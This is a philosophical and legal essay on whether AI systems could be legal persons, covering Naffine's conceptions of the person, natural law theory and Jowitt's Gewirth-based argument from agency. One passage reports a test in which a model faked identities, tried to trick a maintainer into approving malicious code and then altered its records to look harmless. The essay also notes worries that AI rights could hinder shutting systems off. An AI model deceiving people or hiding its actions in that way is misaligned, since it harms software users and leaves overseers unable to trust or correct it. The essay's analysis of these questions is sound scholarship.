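# Natural-law and agency-based accounts of legal personhood for AI

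## What a legal person is, and Naffine's four conceptions of who can be one

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties, a status also called "legal personality". Legal persons can typically own property, make contracts, sue and answer to a court. They are distinguished from things, which persons own and use. Most legal systems recognise both natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are non-human entities, such as companies, with legal rights and duties of their own. Juridical persons need not be groups of people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. Visa Kurki reports in *Legal Personhood* that most writers define a legal person as one that holds rights or duties, or can hold them. Kurki's own "bundle theory" treats legal personality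 as a cluster of separable legal positions, so an entity can hold some of them without the rest.

Moral standing differs from legal status. A moral agent is a being that can act for reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral duties. A healthy adult is both. A newborn is only a patient, and most people would say the same of a dog. A company is a legal person almost everywhere, but philosophers disagree about whether it is a moral agent, and few consider it a moral patient.

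The debate between legal positivists and natural law theorists bears on how closely the legal category of person should follow the moral ones. Legal positivists hold that a rule's validity depends on social facts, such as its enactment by a parliament, and not on its moral merit. Natural law theorists, as the term is used here, hold that moral standards bear on whether a rule is valid law. Murphy (2003), in *Natural Law Jurisprudence*, dates the modern revival of the full-blooded natural law view to John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). The debate doesn't settle how closely the categories should match, because a positivist can accept that a statute making a river a person is valid law and still think that legislators ought to keep the status for moral agents.

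Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, separates instrumental reasons for recognising a legal person from inherent ones. An instrumental reason appeals to convenience. Companies, for example, have legal personality because it lets many people trade, own property and owe debts as one. An inherent reason appeals to what the being is, such as its moral worth or autonomy. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested, on instrumental grounds, making robots "electronic persons" that would themselves be responsible for making good the damage they caused. Chesterman objects that a manufacturer could then send the injured party to a machine that owns nothing. This objection works against the instrumental proposal but not against an inherent claim, because if a being deserves recognition for what it is, problems with liability are a reason to fix liability law. Chesterman concludes that most legal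 systems could give AI systems personality, but that none must and all should refrain for now.

### Legalists and metaphysical realists

Anyone who offers an inherent reason for legal personhood has to name the feature of a being that justifies it. Ngaire Naffine, a legal scholar at the University of Adelaide, has spent more than twenty years sorting and criticising jurists' answers. In *Who are Law's Persons?* (2003), she called the making of legal persons perhaps the greatest political act of law, because it also creates non-persons. The law has never separated the two cleanly. Before the Civil War, American law treated slaves in many respects as property but still held them responsible for their crimes. A company can do business as a person while investors buy and sell it as property. Killing a family pet is not murder, though it may count as damage to the owner's property.

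The 2003 article distinguished three uses of "person" in law: a formal unit, a human being, and a rational, responsible subject. Naffine (2009) expanded these into four positions in *Law's Meaning of Life*. Legalists treat the legal person as a formal device that can apply to anything. The other three groups are metaphysical realists, who think the legal person should match a kind of being that exists before law but disagree about which kind. Rationalists choose the being that reasons and takes responsibility, religionists choose the human being whose life is sacred, and naturalists choose the embodied creature that evolution produced.

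In a 2004 article, *Our legal lives as men, women and persons*, Naffine defended the view that legal relations, not our intrinsic natures, make us persons in law. The last chapter of her 2009 book adds a fifth approach, the "relational" person. She does not advocate the rationalist position, and her view is closer to that of the legalists than to that of any of the realists, though she criticizes the legalists too.

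### Legalists

The Austrian positivist Hans Kelsen held the purest version of this position, that the person is its rights and duties and there is no further being who has them. The Australian jurist David Derham compared the legal person to the number one in arithmetic, which is a unit of the system and not one apple or one orange. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026), a current defense of the view, distinguishes people, a natural kind, from persons, which are artificial entities with rights. It follows the American philosopher John Dewey in refusing to look for any "real entity" inside the corporation.

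Legalism can accommodate companies and, in principle, animals, since a legislature can make either a legal person. But it gives no guidance about who should be one. A legalist can accurately describe the exclusion of slaves, and may personally deplore it, but cannot use legalism to show that it was a mistake about what a slave was. Naffine similarly complains that such theorists stop theorising just where the subject becomes interesting. Anna Grear, in *Law's Entities*, builds on the 2003 typology and prefers the formal conception for its openness, but she concedes that in practice the legal person has tended to be a rational adult actor.

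Grear counts artificial intelligences and robots among the possible new claimants. Applying the legalist view to them extends Naffine's account, since she does not do so when describing Kelsen or Derham. On that view, an AI system is in the same position as a company before company law, and Parliament may make it a person at any time but never has to.

### Rationalists

Rationalists hold that the legal person is a moral agent. Michael Moore, an American philosopher of criminal law, requires persons to be "practical reasoners" who act for reasons. *Law's Meaning of Life* groups Moore with the Oxford theorist John Gardner, with Kant as a background influence. Joshua Jowitt, who bases legal personhood on agency, is a present-day rationalist in this sense.

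Infants and adults with impaired reason are the hard cases for the rationalist. Naffine's book examines several ways of counting them as persons. Ronald Dworkin saw a patient who has lost the power to reason as the author of a life, whose earlier decisions still count. Dena Davis protects the child's "right to an open future". English law gives children more say as their understanding grows, an approach the House of Lords took in the Gillick case on contraceptive advice. These approaches rely on the patient's past reason or the child's future reason, so they don't cover a human being who has never reasoned and never will. The rationalist must either accept that such a human being is not a person or find another ground for personhood.

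Naffine herself extends the rationalist conception to AI. Because that conception depends on mental attributes, it doesn't require a body, and she wrote in 2004 that the rationalist's person "could entail a computer", or an animal of great intelligence if anyone ever found one. Her article was about legal sex, and she was drawing out the implications of other people's premises, not recommending the result. She also quotes the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who holds that we detect persons by looking for intelligent activity and attributing it to a source. Lowe's test is much easier to pass than Moore's. A program can do many things that look intelligent even when it is unclear whether it acts for reasons of its own, and a rationalist who cares about responsibility needs to know whether it does.

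### Naturalists

Naturalists start from Darwin and hold that human beings are animals, and that reasoning is one of the things these animals do. *Law's Meaning of Life* discusses naturalist thinkers with rather different aims. Peter Singer denies that membership of the human species matters morally in itself, Gary Francione would abolish the ownership of animals, and Steven Wise spent years trying to win legal rights for apes.

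The best test case came from Wise's organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project. In the 2010s it asked the New York courts for writs of habeas corpus, the remedy for unlawful detention, on behalf of two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) summarises the evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, pursue goals, communicate, grasp that others have inner lives and punish those who break the group's norms. In *Lavery*, the appeal court refused the writs, holding that none of this showed an ability to bear legal duties or to answer for one's actions. The case began from the kinship of humans and apes, but it was argued largely on evidence of cognition and decided on the rationalists' terms.

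Naffine does not apply naturalism to AI, and it could be used to argue for or against AI personhood. If the important point is that minds differ by degree, a machine with the abilities on that list has a claim to personhood. Ehrett, who opposes AI personhood, thinks that large language models already show many of those abilities. But an AI system with no body and no feelings is further from personhood than a mouse if personhood depends on having a living body that can be hurt.

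### Religionists, Finnis and human nature

Religionists hold that human life is sacred and that the law should therefore recognise every human being. One need not be devout to hold a similar view, and Naffine connects it with the human rights movement as well as the Catholic Church. Dworkin appears again in the same chapter, as does Finnis. Finnis's account of who is a person explains why he is there rather than among the rationalists, even though he counts practical reasonableness, the ability to decide how one's life should go, among the basic goods that law ought to protect. As Naffine quotes him in *Policing the Legal Person* (2024), "people begin at their conception", and each individual has the essence and powers of the soul complete from the outset. On this account, an embryo has a rational nature long before it reasons.

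The religionist view easily counts infants and adults of impaired reason as persons. Companies are harder to fit because they have no life to be sacred. Naffine remarks that corporations "do not feature largely" in analyses that begin from the human being, and a religionist probably has to say that they are treated as persons only for instrumental reasons. If we again extend her account to AI, the view rules out inherent personhood however well a system reasons, because Finnis's persons are human individuals with a human beginning.

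Natural law theory does not by itself favour legal personhood for AI. Someone can believe both that morality limits what counts as valid law and that the morally decisive fact is being human. John Ehrett, a lawyer and former Senate counsel, argues for this position in a piece for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. He attributes to the American Founders the view that rights describe what human beings are. On this view, people speak freely by nature and God is the author of that nature, so government can infringe the right to speak but cannot abolish it. Ehrett argues that once lawyers came to see rights as policy choices, companies could acquire them, and AI systems might be next, which he opposes. He reads *Lavery* as implicitly a natural law decision because the court relied on distinctively human capacities for rights and responsibilities, though he admits that the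 court never justified its premise that laws refer to a human community.

Ehrett also says that AI systems predict words without comprehending them. This is the weakest part of the paper, and his conclusion does not depend on it, because he would refuse personhood even to a system that was more like an animal than a tool. But he needs a reason why rights should follow human nature rather than the capacities that come with it. The free speech example is ambiguous on this point. If people have the right because they are freely speaking beings, any other freely speaking being seems to have the same claim. Ehrett can exclude machines only by holding that a created nature differs in kind from a manufactured one, a theological premise that many natural lawyers would not share.

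Ehrett's warning about disability has more force. He argues that if personhood depends on intelligence, and intelligence is a spectrum, then personhood becomes a spectrum too, with people with intellectual disabilities at the lower end. This is a strong objection to the view that reason is necessary for personhood, but a much weaker one to the view that agency is sufficient, since someone who holds that view can also accept being human or being able to suffer as sufficient.

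### How much of the law is rationalist?

In *Persons in Law* (2009), William Lucy, a legal theorist at Durham, reviewed Naffine's 2009 book warmly but thought its treatment of the rationalist person was the most problematic of the four. He objected that Naffine exaggerates both the power and the range of that conception.

He seems to be right about range. Newborns, people in comas, companies and at least one river are legal persons, and none of them owes that status to an ability to deliberate. Chesterman says people are ordinarily recognized as legal persons simply because they are human. Reason matters later, in deciding who can make a binding contract, conduct a lawsuit or deserve punishment. Naffine's material partly allows for this. The jurist Richard Tur, whom she cites for the rationalist view, ties the ability to sue to "full" legal personality, which implies that there is a lesser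 kind, and she gives a whole chapter to persons of limited reason. Power is harder to judge. *Lavery* is some evidence for Naffine, since the court turned at once to duties and accountability when faced with an unfamiliar claimant, though it would not have asked whether a human baby could bear duties.

Anyone who defends AI personhood on the basis of agency therefore has to show that agency ought to count, whatever the law has done so far. They cannot argue that the law is already built around agents and must, for consistency, recognize AI as well.

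### The Persons Cases

The law's treatment of women shows the same point more clearly. The Persons Cases were mainly English decisions, from the 1860s to the 1920s, on whether women were "persons" under statutes that opened votes, offices and professions to persons. Gwyneth Bebb had earned top marks in law at Oxford, which did not then give women degrees, when she applied to sit the solicitors' preliminary examinations. The Solicitors Act of 1843 referred to any "person", but in 1914 the Court of Appeal confirmed that women were not persons under the Act because they had never been attorneys. Nobody could sensibly have doubted that Bebb could reason. The refusals ended in 1929 with *Edwards v Canada*, in which Lord Sankey asked why the word should not include females and the Privy Council held that women could sit in the Canadian Senate.

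Naffine finds that reply almost glib. The courts recognised women as persons without asking what picture of the person had excluded them, and in her view the picture remained that of a self-governing individual with firm bodily boundaries who never gets pregnant. English law permitted rape within marriage until the 1990s. Finnis is her leading modern example. She argues that if the embryo is a person whose life the law must protect at almost any cost, then a woman becomes an "intermittent" person, whose authority over her own life lapses at conception. Naffine presents this as an implication that Finnis leaves unspoken. His defenders could answer that the law would be recognising two persons and suspending neither, but that would not refute her main point that no man ever has to be a person on those terms.

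Naffine (2025), in *Manning the Law*, uses the history to object to the realist way of thinking. Much of the legal reasoning she studied assumed "a prelegal being suitable for Personhood", a man who was already superior before he came to law. She calls this reasoning circular because men of law took their own standing as evidence of natural superiority, when that standing came from law they had made. Following John Stuart Mill, she says that nobody knows what women would be like in a world without patriarchy, and she adds that nobody knows what men would be like either. The Oxford philosopher Leslie Green disagrees about how fundamental gender is to law, and holds that no leading problem in general jurisprudence depends on any thesis about gender. Green may be right about what law is in general, but it is harder to see how he could be right about who has counted as a person, since the cases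 show judges deciding by sex.

A rationalist can reply that the courts' description was at fault, not their method. If the courts had asked only whether Bebb could choose and act for reasons, they would have had to admit her, so the Persons Cases were wrong by a thin enough standard of agency. Naffine has long been wary of such thin standards. In her 2004 article, rationalist persons meet as minds and not as bodies, which she thinks leaves out much of what human beings are. Her 2024 article ends with a more practical worry, that scholars drawn to the personhood of rivers and artificial intelligence are losing sight of women again.

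## Jowitt's argument from agency to legal personhood

Joshua Jowitt, a legal theorist at Newcastle University, tries to show that agency should count in law regardless of what courts and legislatures have done so far. In *Assessing Contemporary Legislative Proposals for their compatibility with a natural law case* (2020), he argues that a legal system that enforces rights only for legal persons must recognise every agent as a legal person, including any AI system that is an agent. In his view, a rule that excludes an agent is not valid law. The moral part of the argument comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried in *Reason and Morality* (1978) to derive a supreme moral principle from the mere fact that someone is acting.

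Gewirth supplies the first six steps and Jowitt the last three:

1. I act for an end that I have chosen.
2. I therefore value that end.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any end at all.
4. I must therefore claim freedom and well-being as rights.
5. I hold these rights because I am an agent.
6. Every agent therefore holds them. This is the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), which requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents as well as its own.
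7. A rule that contradicts the PGC is not valid law.
8. Where only legal persons can enforce rights, a rule that denies legal personhood to an agent contradicts the PGC.
9. In such a legal system, that rule is not valid law.

### Gewirth's derivation

The steps use "I" because Gewirth reasons from the agent's own point of view, by a method he called "dialectically necessary". Capps and Pattinson explain in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism* that an argument is dialectical if it starts from something a speaker claims and derives what else that claim commits the speaker to, and necessary if no agent could coherently reject the starting claim. An argument from Christian belief binds only Christians, but Gewirth starts from the agent's claim to be acting for a purpose, which nobody can set out to reject without acting for a purpose. He concludes that an agent who denies the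 PGC contradicts its own claim to be an agent, not that rights exist as facts about the world.

Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, works through the argument with an agent called Albert, who cycles to the library to borrow a novel. Albert does this voluntarily, for an end he has chosen. Behaviour counts as voluntary here if Albert feels himself to be its cause, so Beyleveld does not assume that he has free will in any deep sense. Albert also values borrowing the novel, but only in the sense that he wants it enough to get on the bicycle. He may still think he ought to be at home doing his tax return.

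Albert needs a bicycle for this trip but not for telephoning his sister. He needs other things whatever he is trying to do. Gewirth groups these as freedom and well-being, and ranks them by how badly an agent needs them. Life, food and health come first, since Albert cannot act without them. Accurate information ranks lower, because false opening hours would waste his afternoon but leave him able to act, and the chance to learn new skills ranks lower still. Where the rights of two agents conflict, the right to what is more basic prevails.

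Anyone who wants an end ought to take the means it requires or give up the end. Albert can give up the novel, but every end requires freedom and well-being, so giving those up would mean giving up acting. He therefore ought to defend them unless he is willing to accept the damage to his ability to act. Beyleveld insists on this exception. Albert can neglect his health, or even end his life, without contradicting himself, so Beyleveld treats the "generic rights" to freedom and well-being as rights their holder can waive.

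Suppose another agent, Brenda, locks Albert in his house. He cannot reach the library or do much else, so on Gewirth's account he must hold that Brenda ought not to lock him in against his will. He must also hold that she ought to help him if he cannot free himself and she can help without losing anything comparable. Albert is claiming a right when he holds that Brenda has these duties.

Albert must base the right on his agency alone. If he based it on being human, he would have to admit that he would lack it if he were some other kind of agent. But he would need his freedom just as much then, and he has already accepted that he must claim the right for as long as he is an agent. The same reasoning rules out basing it on being a man or being called Albert. Gewirth called this the argument from the sufficiency of agency. Since Brenda is an agent too, Albert must grant her the same rights.

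The argument can include AI because it treats neither being human nor being male as a condition of legal personhood. By the same test, the judges who kept Gwyneth Bebb out of the solicitors' profession relied on her sex, which had nothing to do with her agency.

The derivation is logically valid. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated it into formal logic, repaired some minor faults, and proved it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference. To express what every agent must accept from its own point of view, they adapted a logic designed for words such as "I", whose reference changes with the speaker. Their proof shows that the PGC follows from the premises they encoded, but a sceptic can still question whether every agent has to accept those premises.

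### Does needing something give one a right to it?

Most sceptics object either to the agent's claim to rights or to extending that claim to everyone else. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it, because rights depend on socially established rules. He compared claiming a right where no such rules exist to presenting a cheque in a society without money. R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, objected that an agent can want others to keep out of its way without believing that they ought to.

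Bernard Williams made a similar point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Jowitt answers him at length in *The Necessary Moral Foundation of Law* (2018), a doctoral thesis that Beyleveld co-supervised. Williams accepted that agents do not want others to frustrate their ends. But he argued that if Albert declines to say that Brenda ought not to lock him in, he is not saying that she is permitted to, because he could be making no claim at all about what she ought to do.

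Jowitt has two replies. The first is that people act only for ends they care about, and someone who doesn't object to interference cannot care about his own ends. The second is that Brenda must in any case decide whether to interfere. If she does, she abandons her own claim to be left alone, and if she holds back, she recognises Albert's. Neither reply works. A tennis player cares about winning the point and tries hard to stop the opponent from winning it, without thinking that the opponent does wrong by playing well. Albert could think about his freedom in the same way, and fight for it without supposing that whoever takes it has wronged him. Albert cannot give up agency as he could give up tennis, but that makes his need greater without giving him a claim on Brenda. Brenda has no claim to abandon unless she has already made one, and Williams denies that she must make one.

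Beyleveld is the argument's most thorough defender. In *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), he restated the derivation in finer steps and defended each one. He derives Albert's right from his need through a claim about what Albert ought to have. If Albert ought to have his freedom whenever that is possible, and Brenda's interference would take it away, then from Albert's point of view Brenda ought not to interfere. But "ought" seems to shift in meaning, from advice to Albert about how to achieve his purposes to an instruction to Brenda, who has purposes of her own.

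Beyleveld later added a cleverer argument. If Albert were impartial and treated Brenda's needs exactly as he treats his own, he would have to grant her the generic rights. But impartiality only extends to Brenda the attitude Albert already has towards himself, so that attitude must already have amounted to a claim of right. Beyleveld thinks this refutes all scepticism about the step, but it probably doesn't. An impartial Albert owes Brenda something because he has made her needs his concern, and nothing has yet made his needs her concern. The assumption of impartiality supplies the reason to care about someone else that the critics said was missing.

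Beyleveld has a fallback argument for those who remain unconvinced. Anyone who accepts the first three steps and also believes that others deserve equal concern and respect must accept the PGC. Governments that endorse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already profess something like this belief, since it declares all human beings equal in dignity and rights. This argument is much safer but less useful for AI. Beyleveld notes that the Declaration requires impartiality between human beings, while the PGC requires it between agents. He closes the gap partly by arguing again that every agent must claim the generic rights, so someone who rejects that step can limit equal concern to human beings. The fallback therefore leaves open whether an AI system is one of the "others" who deserve equal concern, which is the question the argument was supposed to answer.

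If an agent must claim a right, the remaining steps of Gewirth's argument look fairly secure. Jowitt considers the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard's objection that universalising my self-interest shows only that you may rationally pursue yours. He replies that respect for other agents is necessary. A better reply is that Korsgaard's point applies to interests but not to rights. If Albert has a right because he is an agent, he cannot deny it to Brenda, who is also an agent. But this reply works only for someone who has already justified the step from need to right.

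### An agent who does not care

Gewirth's view is a form of what philosophers call "constitutivism", which derives moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch attacked such views in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Gewirth is right that Brenda contradicts her own agency when she locks Albert in, she may answer that she is happy to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent without caring about what agency requires. Enoch compares this with chess, where a player has a reason to try to win only if there is a reason to play. He asks what reason there is to be an agent.

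The usual constitutivist answer is that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents in the same way. Brenda has to exercise her agency even to decide whether she cares about it. Jowitt adds that somebody who wants to die still needs some freedom and well-being to bring that about. This is a good answer to the chess comparison, but it shows only that Brenda cannot avoid acting, not that she has to be troubled by an inconsistency. Philippa Foot made a similar point in 1972 when she wrote that someone who sees no reason to obey morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

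Jowitt's other replies to Enoch are weaker. He says that "shmagent" is just another word for "agent", as a German sentence about snow means the same as its English translation. But Enoch uses the word for a being with a different attitude. Jowitt also finds Enoch inconsistent for arguing, in a later book, that nobody can escape deliberation. Enoch argued there that we are justified in believing in moral truths because we cannot deliberate without them, which is not the same as saying that those truths come from agency.

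Enoch's objection is weaker in law than in ethics. A judge who wonders whether to apply a statute is already asking what there is reason to do, and under any theory of law, a judge who didn't mind contradictions would be a bad judge.

### Bare agency

Jowitt sets the threshold for legal personhood at "bare" or "noumenal" agency. Kant used "noumenal" for things considered apart from how they appear to the senses. Jowitt (2021), in *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings*, defines a bare agent as what remains of an agent without its subjective characteristics. Such an agent can choose to act because it desires a particular end, and does not merely follow a reflex or an instinct. Its species and body do not matter, and intelligence alone is not enough. Jowitt assumes, without defending it, the standard philosophical view that to act is, roughly, to do something intentionally.

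Bare agency is a "sufficient, though not necessary" condition for legal personhood. A legal system in which rights depend on personhood must recognise every bare agent as a legal person, but it may also recognise others, such as newborns, companies and rivers. Jowitt (2026) keeps this formula in *A constitutivist account of legal personality* and sorts legal persons into two tiers.

The formula lets Jowitt avoid the conclusion that human beings who will never reason cannot be legal persons, but it does not explain what anyone owes them. Gewirth thought that beings who come close to agency hold the generic rights in proportion to how close they come. Beyleveld rejects this because only an agent can waive a right. He therefore has to base the protection of such human beings on other duties, including a duty of caution in case they are agents.

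### Why an immoral rule would not be law

Jowitt's *Agency, Morality and Law* (2023) gives the fullest defence of the claim that a rule must be morally permissible under the PGC to be legally valid. According to his Newcastle University staff page, *Dr Joshua Jowitt*, the book is the published form of his doctorate, and a second book, on legal personality, is under contract. The 2023 book is a work of general legal theory, but it supports the case for AI personhood by defending the step from morality to legal validity against moral sceptics and contemporary positivists.

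The reasoning in Jowitt's thesis begins with Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword's description of law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". A rule can succeed in this enterprise only if it gives people an adequate reason to comply. The PGC gives every agent an overriding reason not to violate generic rights, so a rule that requires such a violation cannot give anyone an adequate reason to comply and fails as law.

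Jowitt leaves legislators a good deal of freedom. The PGC does not determine which side of the road people should drive on. A country with plenty of food may let farmers keep their surplus crops, though a country where people would starve as a result may not. Jowitt also follows Beyleveld and Brownsword in allowing a rule to keep the force of law where the PGC is hard to apply and its application leaves reasonable doubt. This concession could matter a great deal for AI, because a statute that denies an AI system personhood could apparently remain valid as long as people can reasonably doubt whether the system is an agent.

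Positivists reject this reasoning. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another". The rule in Bebb's case kept her from becoming a solicitor however bad it was, and anyone who denies that it was law has to explain what the Court of Appeal was applying. H. L. A. Hart, the leading English positivist of the twentieth century, thought that students of law gain nothing by leaving out wicked rules that are otherwise like other laws. He held that a rule is valid if it meets the "rule of recognition", the standard that the legal system's officials actually use to identify law. In Britain, roughly, whatever Parliament and the monarch enact is law.

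Jowitt replies that Hart never explains why officials should accept their rule of recognition, and that without a moral reason to accept it, law reverts to commands backed by threats. He finds the same gap in Hans Kelsen, who traced legal validity to a "basic norm" that lawyers simply presuppose. But a positivist does not need to fill this gap, because the legal system will still function if officials accept the rule out of habit or ambition. Whether they ought to accept it is a separate question, which a positivist can answer on moral grounds. A positivist could even agree with Jowitt that a judge must refuse to apply a rule that violates the PGC, and still call that rule law.

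In his summary, Jowitt writes in symbols that a moral reason not to do something outweighs a legal reason to do it. But a legal reason must exist to be outweighed, so this doesn't show that an immoral law is invalid. To reach that conclusion, Jowitt needs the premise that law must guide people by giving them adequate reasons. Wicked laws guide people in another sense, since people adjust their behaviour to avoid prison. A positivist will accept that law guides conduct in this everyday sense and reject the stronger one. The argument depends most on the steps from morality to legal validity and from need to right, and both are open to serious doubt.

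Jowitt's 2021 article on novel beings relies only on the second of these. It concludes that it is "at least morally desirable" for a legal system to recognise the moral rights of all agents, and to make them legal persons where that recognition requires it. A positivist can agree with this and campaign for a new statute. The difference would matter in court if Parliament passed an act excluding an AI system that was clearly an agent. A judge who accepted Jowitt's stronger view would have to treat the exclusion as not law, while a judge who accepted only the weaker one could apply the act with regret and leave the remedy to Parliament.

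## Applying the agency test to AI systems and to legislation

Engineers call an AI system an "agent" when it pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. Philosophers often mean something more demanding, such as choosing one's own goals or responding to moral reasons. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) draws a similar distinction between basic, autonomous and moral agency.

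Jowitt's threshold, bare agency, requires the ability to choose ends. Unsupervised pursuit of a goal is not enough, because a program could pursue a goal as automatically as a plant grows towards the light. The threshold does not require an agent to respond to moral reasons. Gewirth tries to show that morality binds every being that acts for purposes, so he cannot begin by assuming that the being already cares about morality. A thief who never thinks about morality is still an agent. Jowitt's test is therefore easier to pass than the one in *Lavery*, which depended on the ability to bear legal duties.

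An end can be an agent's own even when someone else proposed it. A librarian who fetches a book for a reader adopts the reader's end, and could have refused. So an AI system can pass the test even if its tasks come from users, but only if it chooses to take them on. There is no settled account of what it would mean for a program to choose.

### Does the threshold require consciousness?

Jowitt defines a bare agent by its ability to act on a desire for an end, and whether that requires consciousness depends on what a desire is. The philosopher Christian List gives an undemanding account of agency in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021). Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises List's account as requiring states that represent how things are, states that encode how the agent would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both.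 Firms and courts meet that definition, and an AI system could meet it without feeling anything. List's paper discusses consciousness only later, as a possible ground for a stronger moral status.

Gewirth's derivation seems to require that agents be conscious. It starts from what agents must think about their own purposes, and Albert, the cyclist in Beyleveld's example, claims his freedom because his purposes matter to him. In *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*, Beyleveld and Pattinson list self-consciousness and the ability to experience pain among the mental capacities an agent must have. If they are right, nobody can settle whether an AI system is an agent without settling whether it is conscious. Jowitt relies on the same derivation, so his threshold probably requires consciousness too, though his definition leaves this open.

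Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think that such a requirement would be unjust. They ground political personhood in higher cognitive faculties, and argue that it would be seriously wrong to hold the first machines that match humans in those faculties to a standard no such machine can meet. Their argument, which draws on John Rawls's political philosophy, may better support personhood for a system that feels nothing, but it does not solve the problem for a derivation like Gewirth's, which starts from what matters to the agent.

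### What behaviour can show

Fourie describes a 2026 case in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, was running cyber-security tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5. In pursuing its goal, the model researched human software maintainers, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

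This is plainly goal pursuit with little supervision. It counts against one reason Formosa and colleagues gave in 2025 for denying agency to AI systems, which was that such systems stay within pre-programmed objectives and show no true goal-directed behaviour. Fourie treats the deception as evidence of "instrumental goals", which a system adopts because they help it reach its original goal.

But a system can choose a means without choosing an end. Chess programs find moves that their programmers never thought of, and few people conclude that the programs want to win. The cover-up is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the model could predict what a maintainer would find suspicious. Even so, the model may have wanted to complete the task and chosen deception as a way to do it, or training may have left it with a tendency to produce whatever steps complete a task, without wanting anything.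 There would be stronger evidence of wanting if a model dropped its task for a purpose of its own and kept to that purpose when circumstances changed, although a determined sceptic could explain that in the same two ways.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) surveyed a wider range of evidence and proposed three necessary conditions for being a person in the philosophical sense: agency, theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others) and self-awareness. Language models sometimes beat humans on tests of theory of mind, but small changes in wording could change the results. Some models could predict their own behaviour, or describe a habit they had learned in training even though the training data never described it. Ward found no tests of self-reflection, the ability to evaluate and change one's own aims, and concluded that the evidence overall was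 mixed and "surprisingly inconclusive".

Ward's paper dates from January 2025 and discusses models such as GPT-4, so it understates what AI systems can now do. Its agency condition requires a system to adapt robustly to achieve coherent goals, which is easier to satisfy for systems that behave like Mythos 5. The gap on self-reflection matters more for Jowitt, because examining and revising one's aims comes closest to choosing ends. Ward also counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals, which leaves open whether it really has them. Jowitt needs an answer to that question, because he derives rights from actually being an agent.

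### Treating apparent agents as agents

Better tests would not remove the difficulty entirely. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, point out that Albert knows directly that he is an agent, but can judge whether Brenda is one only by comparing her behaviour with what he would expect of an agent. Even if her behaviour matches, she might be an automaton without a mind. This is the philosophical problem of other minds, and it applies to humans as much as to machines.

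They answer by comparing the two mistakes Albert could make. If he treats Brenda as an agent and she is not one, he needlessly restricts his own freedom to some extent, but denies no agent its rights. If he treats her as a mere thing and she is an agent, he violates the PGC. Since the PGC binds him absolutely, he must not run that risk when he can avoid it. So he must treat any being that behaves like an agent as one, and wholly discount the possibility that it isn't. They call such a being an "ostensible agent". They acknowledge that this is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God's existence because of what one stands to lose otherwise.

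Søren Holm and John Coggon objected in 2009 that a bare logical possibility of agency should not count, and that nobody knows what would serve the interests of "an embryo or a computer or a brick". Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that they never claimed bricks should be respected. They sort beings by behaviour. Normal adults and the androids of *Blade Runner* clearly behave like agents, while dolphins and small children are uncertain cases. Dogs, plants and computers with some self-regulating functions show only some of the behaviour expected of agents, and rocks show none. Beyleveld and Pattinson say the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider* would have a serious claim to be an ostensible agent.

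Current AI systems converse and plan at least as well as that car. But Beyleveld and Pattinson reserve full rights for beings that can also take on duties and waive their rights. Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt can change how language models behave. A system that gives up a right under one phrasing and insists on it under another has not clearly waived it. Under Beyleveld and Pattinson's scheme, today's most capable systems are probably in the same category as the dolphins and small children. People would owe them some protection but would not have to grant them the generic rights.

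In Beyleveld and Pattinson's precautionary argument, behaviour matters because it makes it possible to deal with a being as an agent, for instance by holding it to a duty. They never treat behaviour as proof of a mind. Their argument is therefore less vulnerable than one might expect to the common worry that language models learn from human writing and so imitate agents whether or not they are agents.

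The harm from mistakes is a more serious problem. Albert loses little by being polite to an automaton, but a society that gave rights to millions of mindless programs could lose a great deal. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, report that Yoshua Bengio and other prominent figures oppose AI rights because they could make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. If people died because nobody would switch off a machine that turned out to have no mind, the mistake would violate the most basic rights of real agents. Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the risks of attributing moral status too freely are the more likely ones in the short term.

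Beyleveld and Pattinson do let precaution give way to more important requirements of the PGC. But because they discount all doubt about an ostensible agent, they give its claims full weight in any such conflict. Alexander and Simon think the law could manage the conflict over off-switches. It already allows quarantine and detention before trial, and suspending a system while storing its weights and state is reversible, unlike deleting it. Their solution is persuasive for shutdowns, but it doesn't help with an AI system's claims to property or voting rights.

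The argument is also too demanding for anyone who is not a radical sceptic. Most people think they have good reason to believe that other humans are agents, because humans share an ancestry and have similar brains. Beyleveld and Pattinson answer that such evidence depends on untestable assumptions. That may be true, but every court makes those assumptions daily. Once we accept them, the likelihood of each mistake matters as well as its severity, and the argument supports only a duty to give weight to an AI system's possible agency in proportion to the evidence.

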